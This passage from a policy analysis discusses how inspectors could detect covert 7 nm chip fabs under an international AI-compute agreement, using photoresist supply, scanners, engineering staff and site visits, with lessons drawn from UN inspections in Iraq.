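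Governments could shorten the period without a signal by monitoring deliveries before the limits on chip production take effect. If monitoring starts 12 months early and stops any new stock from reaching the hidden programme, its perishable materials will be a year older when the limits begin. The 23 months would shrink to 11, and some resists and slurries might already be unusable. A state could run the fab during that year to use the materials before they expired, but producing the chips would still be legal then, and inspectors could look for the chips as well as the fab. Early monitoring would do little against a state that made its own resist and slurry.

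### Materials, machines, staff and sites

In the Iraqi case, sales records exposed a programme that site visits had missed, which supports Baker's proposal to monitor suppliers' sales for purchases that declared fabs don't account for. But such purchases would be much harder to spot in the chip industry, because the reference fab's needs are a small fraction of ordinary trade.

Scher and Thiergart stress in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that building a covert supply chain is difficult. Even with a stockpile of materials, a state still has to obtain machines, install them and get a 7 nm process to work. A stockpile therefore mainly helps a state that already has a working fab, or one that can secretly move machines and experienced staff out of a declared fab.

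Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become more feasible as dangerous AI systems need less computing power. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed each year, 5,000 wafers a month would be as useful in two years as 20,000 are now. Inspectors would then have to find smaller fabs, whose smaller purchases of materials are easier to hide in ordinary trade.

Proposed treaty text on chip production concentrates on fabs and the machines inside them, which seems the right priority because machines are much easier to count than liquids. The six scanners in the reference fab would be less than 2% of the roughly 343 ASML immersion scanners in China. Inspectors could not reliably notice if 2% of the country's photoresist went missing, but they could notice if six machines with known serial numbers did. Finding a scanner in an undeclared building would also be much stronger evidence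 than finding a discrepancy in chemical records.

UN inspectors in Iraq tagged sensitive equipment and required notice before anyone moved it. The system had weaknesses that would also matter for chipmaking equipment. Iraq said bombing had destroyed four machines for filling containers with bacteria, but it could not show UNSCOM inspectors any scrap. It also moved chemical-weapons equipment around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. A state could claim to have dismantled an old scanner for parts. Inspectors would need to see the remains and track the valuable modules, especially since second-hand parts are already traded.

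Watching machines also has the same limit as watching neon. If inspectors miss the purchase of a machine before the agreement, the fab may not have to buy another, because the machine lasts for years. Materials and spare modules give inspectors later chances to find the fab.

Staff are harder to replace secretly. By Iraq's account, its biological programme had only about 18 people at one stage, whereas Fujian Jinhua's pilot line relied on roughly 300 engineers from UMC. Inspectors could ask where a declared fab's lithography engineers had gone, and an agreement could protect people who reported a violation. One senior defector can reveal more than years of inspections, as the case of Hussein Kamel shows. But inspectors cannot count on a defection, and a state can threaten its engineers' families.

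A site visit should be more conclusive for a hidden fab than it was at Al Hakam. Fermenters have many civilian uses, but a line of scanners can only be making chips, so the main difficulty is finding the building. Secret production inside a declared fab would be harder to recognise. According to UNMOVIC, UN inspectors visited an Iraqi vaccine plant several times between 1991 and 1995 and thought it was legitimate. Iraq later admitted making a biological agent there, and converting the plant had required only minor changes.

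Resist use could reveal that a declared fab, supposedly making only older chips, is also making 7 nm chips, even if inspectors see nothing unusual about its machines or staff. The repeated DUV exposures for 7 nm chips use much more ArF resist per wafer than simpler products do. Inspectors could compare the resist used with the number of blank wafers, then test a few unfinished wafers from the line. This check would work even if the fab bought all its supplies legally and its stockpiles never ran out.
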